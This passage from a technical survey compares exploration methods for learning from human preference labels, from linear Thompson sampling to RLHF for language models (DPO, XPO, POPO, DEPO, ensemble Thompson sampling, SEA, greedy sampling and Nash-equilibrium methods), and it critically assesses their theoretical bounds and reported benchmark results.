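Finally, Efroni and colleagues find that drawing the reward is the slowest part of their algorithm, because computing V^(−1/2) takes about d³ operations. With 1,000 states, two actions and ten steps, that is eight billion operations per episode, or 400 times as many as planning. They therefore use the same kind of determinant rule as LRPO-OD. If the learner updates the matrix only when its determinant has doubled, it does so at most about 25,000 times in a million episodes, and the regret bound grows only in a less important term.

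A learner with few labels can avoid the matrix square root altogether. It draws a standard normal vector z₀ and one standard normal number z_k for each past comparison x_k, and computes

θ̃ = θ̂ + βV⁻¹(√λ·z₀ + Σ z_k x_k).

The vector in brackets has covariance V, so θ̃ has covariance β²V⁻¹, as required. With 2,000 features and 1,000 labels, computing θ̃ takes about six million operations if the learner already has V⁻¹. This method works because the reward is linear in known features. A neural network that learns its own features has no fixed matrix V, so the learner has to approximate the posterior, for example by bootstrapping.

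## Does the trade-off carry over to language models?

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This is a decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The transitions are deterministic because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. The states form a tree rooted at the prompt, and each complete response is a trajectory from the root to a leaf.

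In robotics, the learner controls only the policies and has to accept the trajectories they produce. With a language model, the learner can sample 100 responses to a prompt and show the human any two of them. That gives 4,950 possible pairs, few enough for a computer to check them all and find the most uncertain one.

But 100 responses are a tiny part of the tree. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens. Dynamic programming doesn't help, because no two paths through the tree lead to the same state. The learner can only choose among responses sampled from the model, or train the model to write different ones.

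The reward model also differs, since it is usually a neural network that scores a prompt and a response together. There are then no fixed features and no exact confidence ellipsoid, so optimistic and randomized learners both need a substitute.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Training usually starts from a reference model π_ref, which has already learned from example responses, and a penalty keeps the new model close to it. For a given prompt, the learner maximizes

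E[r(y)] − (1/η)·KL(π‖π_ref).

Here r(y) is the reward of response y, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the responses that π writes. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as π favours responses that the reference model rarely writes. A large η means a weak penalty. (Many papers write β for 1/η.)

The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

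π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y)·e^(ηr(y)).

Suppose the reference model writes response A (reward 0) 99% of the time and response B (reward 1) 1% of the time. The best policy writes B about 3% of the time for η = 1, 60% for η = 5 and 99.6% for η = 10, but it never becomes fully deterministic.

Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = (1/η)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when a human compares two responses to the same prompt. Every policy therefore implies a reward difference for every pair of responses, and the learner can fit the policy directly to the labels. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this by minimizing

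L(π) = −Σ log σ( (1/η)·[log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))] ),

where y⁺ is the preferred response of each pair and y⁻ the other one. This is the logistic regression used for linear rewards, with the implied reward difference in place of ⟨θ, x⟩. DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor an RL oracle.

### Optimism as one extra term

Online DPO samples two responses from the current policy, gets a preference label, refits the policy and repeats. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) call this passive exploration and prove that it can fail. Their example has two possible responses, and the reference model almost never writes the better one. For any η above about 11.5, there is a reference model of this kind for which, with constant probability, every policy in the first e^(η/8)/2 rounds is clearly worse than the best one. That is about 31 rounds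 for η = 33 and about 134,000 for η = 100.

Their algorithm, XPO, takes one response from the current policy and the other from the reference model. It then minimizes

L(π) + α·Σ log π(ỹ_i),

where the ỹ_i are the reference model's responses from past rounds and α sets the strength of exploration. The extra term lowers the probability of responses that the reference model already writes, which leaves more for the others.

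The constant in the reward formula is the best achievable value of the penalized objective. A policy π therefore implies that this value is r(ỹ) − (1/η)·log(π(ỹ)/π_ref(ỹ)), which rises as log π(ỹ) falls. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, the learner picks one that implies a high best value. This is optimistic in much the same way as picking the most favourable weight vector in the ellipsoid.

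In the example with A and B, suppose η = 10 and the learner considers only policies that imply a reward difference between −1 and 1. If the reference model has written only A so far and no label compares A with B, XPO chooses the policy that implies B's reward is higher by 1. This policy writes B 99.6% of the time, so the human soon compares B with A. A passive learner that starts from the reference model draws A twice in 98% of its first rounds and learns nothing from those comparisons.

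With high probability, the best of XPO's policies after T rounds is within about

(V + R)·e^(2R)·√(C·log|Π|/T)

of the optimum, up to logarithms. R is the largest total reward, V limits the implied rewards, and |Π| is the number of policies under consideration. C is the coverability, the smallest number for which a single distribution gives every response at least 1/C of the probability that any of the policies gives it. For two responses, a coin toss gives C ≤ 2, however rarely the reference model writes B. XPO thus avoids the exponential dependence on η.

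However, the theorem assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum in every round. Unless the penalty is strong enough, the extra term makes the objective non-convex, even for policies built from linear features. Xie and colleagues expect the minimization to become harder as the penalty weakens, and in the limit the objective becomes a standard form of optimism with no known efficient solution in general. XPO therefore still requires a hard search, but in a form that gradient descent can attempt on a real language model.

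XPO was tested on a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B in three rounds of training, with labels from a preference model. On AlpacaEval 2, an automated chat benchmark, XPO scored 29.4, compared with 27.3 for the same training without its extra term. On Arena-Hard, another automated chat benchmark, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. But scores on these benchmarks can vary by three to four points between random seeds, so both gains could be due to chance.

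### Large reward differences

Like κ, the factor e^(2R) in XPO's bound comes from the flat ends of the sigmoid. It is about 400 for R = 3 and 22,000 for R = 5, and the number of labels grows with the square of this factor.

Chen and colleagues' 2025 method, POPO, avoids this by using preference regret, the loss in the probability of beating a comparator. Suppose the comparator is 10 points worse than the best policy. A policy 2 points below the best then loses only 0.0003 in win probability, so preference regret gives little weight to a gap that would be hard to detect from the labels. The same gap becomes visible once the learner switches to a better comparator. POPO's exploration term is the win probability that the policy implies for itself against the comparator.

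Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use the design matrix V again in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their method, DEPO, represents a response by averaging the reference model's last-layer activations over the tokens and randomly projecting the average to 512 numbers. With these vectors as features, the learner can compute V and the exploration bonus as in the linear case. DEPO adds the bonus inside the sigmoid of a POPO-style exploration term.

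They compared four methods with the same base model, preference model and number of training rounds. These are the results after three rounds:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 score | Win rate on prompts like those in training (%) | Medium coding problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1 | 72.5 | 14.5 |
| XPO | 38.2 | 72.9 | 15.2 |
| POPO | 40.1 | 73.2 | 15.0 |
| DEPO | 41.6 | 74.1 | 18.8 |

The coding test used a different model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and got its labels by checking which of two programs passed more test cases.

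DEPO's advantage probably doesn't come from the bonus. In practice, the learner computes bonuses only for past pairs and rescales them so that the median is about 0.02. These bonuses don't depend on the new policy, so they only shift each past pair to a slightly different point on the sigmoid. A shift of 0.02 changes a pair's weight in the exploration term's gradient by at most 2%. The rescaling also keeps a typical bonus from shrinking as labels accumulate, although it does shrink in the theory.

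The theoretical improvement also has a problem. The exploration part of the regret bound is generally of order d√T, times a factor that is still exponential in the reward scale. Zhang and colleagues replace d√T with √(dT/γ), plus a term that doesn't grow with T, if the comparisons cover every direction of the feature space with an average strength of at least γ. But their feature differences have length at most 1, so γ is at most 1/d, and √(dT/γ) is never smaller than d√T.

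Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can stop the learner from exploring. In DEPO's experiments, however, this choice gave a win rate of 92.5%, compared with 91.7% when one response came from the previous policy and the other from the reference model. The average reward was also higher, at 0.21 compared with −2.63. Zhang and colleagues suggest that responses from the reference model make the comparisons too easy.

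### Random draws from a set of neural networks

A randomized learner needs a way to draw plausible reward functions. One way is to train an ensemble, which is a set of reward networks that start from different random weights and train on the same labels. Their predictions tend to be similar for responses like those in the data and to differ for others. The learner picks one network at random in place of drawing from the posterior. More generally, an epistemic neural network takes a random index as an extra input, and each value of the index gives a different plausible reward function.

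Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used ten small networks on top of Gemini Nano, a small Google language model. A penalty for moving away from the initial weights kept the ten from becoming too similar. Their best rule, double Thompson sampling, works as follows:

1. Gemini Nano writes 100 responses to a prompt.
2. The learner draws one of the ten reward networks and picks its favourite response.
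3. It draws again until a network has a different favourite. After 30 failed attempts, it picks the second response uniformly at random.
4. A simulated rater compares the two responses.

This is the two-draw scheme of Dueling Posterior Sampling, except that it searches 100 candidates instead of planning. Ten networks are a crude substitute for a posterior. For a linear reward, ten independent Gaussian draws could all fail to be optimistic up to 18% of the time. A linear learner makes new draws each round, but the ensemble only updates the same ten networks. If none of them scores a good response highly, the learner may overlook it for a long time.

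The rater was a reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro, and its preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model. Dwaracherla and colleagues compared double Thompson sampling with three other rules for choosing pairs of responses. Passive exploration shows two random responses. Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward network and favours responses with high scores. Infomax picks the pair whose win probability varies most across the ensemble, which is similar to choosing the pair with the largest exploration bonus.

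Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that this is because infomax keeps refining its estimates for responses already estimated to be poor.

These experiments trained only the reward networks. In the performance tests, the learner picked the highest-scoring of 100 responses from the unchanged language model. Asghari and colleagues got their tenfold saving with a method that also trains the language model.

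### Thompson sampling against XPO

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SEA, a method that trains the language model together with a reward ensemble. SEA picks the first response by Thompson sampling. If ordinary users see the responses, both should be good, so SEA picks the second with another random draw. If paid annotators label them instead, SEA picks the response whose comparison with the first is most uncertain. It then trains the language model on the new labels and on extra labels generated by the reward ensemble.

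SEA was tested on a summarization task with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. It needed one-fifth to one-half as many labels as passive online DPO to reach the same win rates. XPO's final performance was slightly better than passive DPO's for the smallest model and worse for the two larger ones.

This directly compares a randomized method with an optimistic one for a given number of labels, but it doesn't isolate the effect of how pairs are chosen. SEA also uses a reward ensemble, a shortlist of candidates and the extra labels, all of which XPO lacks. The judge in these tests was a deterministic reward model, so the Bradley–Terry assumption behind XPO's guarantee didn't hold.

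In another experiment, Liu and colleagues changed only the selection rule within SEA. Picking the most uncertain pair produced the worst responses during training, and two Thompson draws produced the best. The final policy was best with the mixed rule for paid annotators, second best with the most uncertain pair, and worst with two Thompson draws. They explain that two good responses are often too similar for the model to learn much from them.

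The mixed rule combines a random draw with an uncertainty bonus. Finding the most uncertain opponent is hard when the learner has to search all policies, but on a shortlist the learner only has to score each candidate. The same is true of an optimistic rule that adds a bonus to the ensemble's average score. Optimism therefore takes hardly more computation than a random draw on a shortlist, so the main reason for preferring randomization no longer applies.

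Neither Liu and colleagues nor Dwaracherla and colleagues tested such an optimistic rule in their own system, so their experiments can't show whether optimism or randomization needs fewer labels with the same data and computing power.

### Does the learner need to explore at all?

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that with a KL penalty, a learner can do without both optimism and random rewards. In each round, their learner fits the reward to the labels and computes the best penalized policy for that estimate. It then compares a response from this policy with one from the reference model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its regret is at most of order

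e^η·d·log(NT/δ),

where d is the Eluder dimension and N is the number of reward functions under consideration, one of which must be correct. This grows only with the logarithm of T, compared with √T for learners without a penalty.

The proof relies on two effects of the penalty. First, the best policy for any reward function gives each response between e^(−η) and e^η times its probability under the reference model. A response that is likely under the best policy therefore can't be too rare under the reference model, so sampling from the reference model explores enough. Second, a small change to the best policy hardly changes the penalized objective, so the loss grows with the square of the estimation error. Errors that shrink like 1/√t add up to order √T, as in the regret proof for optimism, but their squares add up only to order log T.

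The factor e^η is 2.7 for η = 1 and about 22,000 for η = 10. At η = 10, ignoring all other factors, e^η·log T falls below √T only after about 340 billion rounds. XPO's analysis finds that passive DPO can also need exponentially many rounds, which suggests that the exponential factor isn't just a weakness of the proof. The greedy result is therefore most useful when the penalty is strong.

Wu and colleagues tested their rule in a simulation with six possible responses and linear preferences. Greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than the optimistic methods. They set η = 1. At that setting, an optimal policy can't make any response more than 2.7 times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so the simulation doesn't test a weak penalty.

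The experiments by Dwaracherla and colleagues provide some evidence on this because they tested Boltzmann exploration, which is close to greedy sampling. It picks from the reference model's responses with probabilities proportional to e^(r/τ), which approximates the best penalized policy for η = 1/τ. Low temperatures τ, which correspond to a weak penalty, worked best, but Boltzmann exploration still did much worse than double Thompson sampling. Using a different temperature for each response didn't help.

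For one prompt, the simulated rater preferred one of two responses 57.5% of the time. After 40,000 labels, double Thompson sampling correctly predicted that this response would win, while Boltzmann exploration still predicted the other.

### Preferences that go in circles

People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no reward function can describe such a cycle. The learner can instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, after taking the penalty into account. Greedy sampling has the same logarithmic regret here and doesn't need confidence sets, but the learner must compute the equilibrium for its estimated preferences in every round.

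Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, show that the fast rates don't depend on the KL penalty. In their model, the probability of preferring one response depends on φᵀΘφ′, where φ and φ′ are the responses' features and Θ is an unknown matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. The model allows cyclic preferences. For any strongly convex penalty, greedy sampling has regret of order η·d⁴·(log T)²/C_min, which removes the factor e^η. Greedy sampling can do without deliberate exploration here because the bound assumes that the available responses cover the feature space, and C_min measures how well they do.

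Simpler methods update the policy directly from the labels without computing an equilibrium. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that one of them, INPO, can need a number of samples exponential in η. When η = 100, INPO can have a 95% chance of making no real progress in its first 900 million samples. An earlier method by Ye and colleagues avoids this, but it needs an explicit model of the preferences and a minimax oracle, which finds the best policy against the strongest opponent.

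Nan and colleagues propose two other methods. The table summarizes what each method needs:

| Method | Guarantee | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| INPO | Can need e^(η/4) samples | Minimizing a preference loss |
| ENPO | No exponential factor in η | Preference loss, plus a search for informative opponents |
| Ye and colleagues | Regret √T, no exponential factor in η | Preference model and minimax oracle |
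| BENPO | Regret log T | Additional oracles |
| Greedy sampling with a KL penalty | Regret e^η·log T | Equilibrium of the estimated preferences |

ENPO searches for opponents that expose parts of the game where the learner has little data. This search is again a maximization over policies, which the version for real language models replaces with a simpler surrogate. Nan and colleagues report that this version consistently outperformed the other methods they tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same amount of compute.

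### What the base model can already write

A selection rule can only choose from the responses on the shortlist. If the base model writes a certain good response once in a million attempts, a shortlist of 100 contains it for about one prompt in 10,000. The learner would need to generate about 690,000 responses to have an even chance of seeing it. The learner may need only a few labels to recognize the response as good, but finding it takes a lot of computation. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) studies how the base model affects the computation needed for exploration.

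Training the language model between queries can help because it makes good responses more common on later shortlists. Liu and colleagues compared SEA with a version that trained only the reward ensemble and always drew candidates from the original model, as Dwaracherla and colleagues had done. This version stopped improving once the ensemble converged, because the fixed model limited the responses it could choose from.
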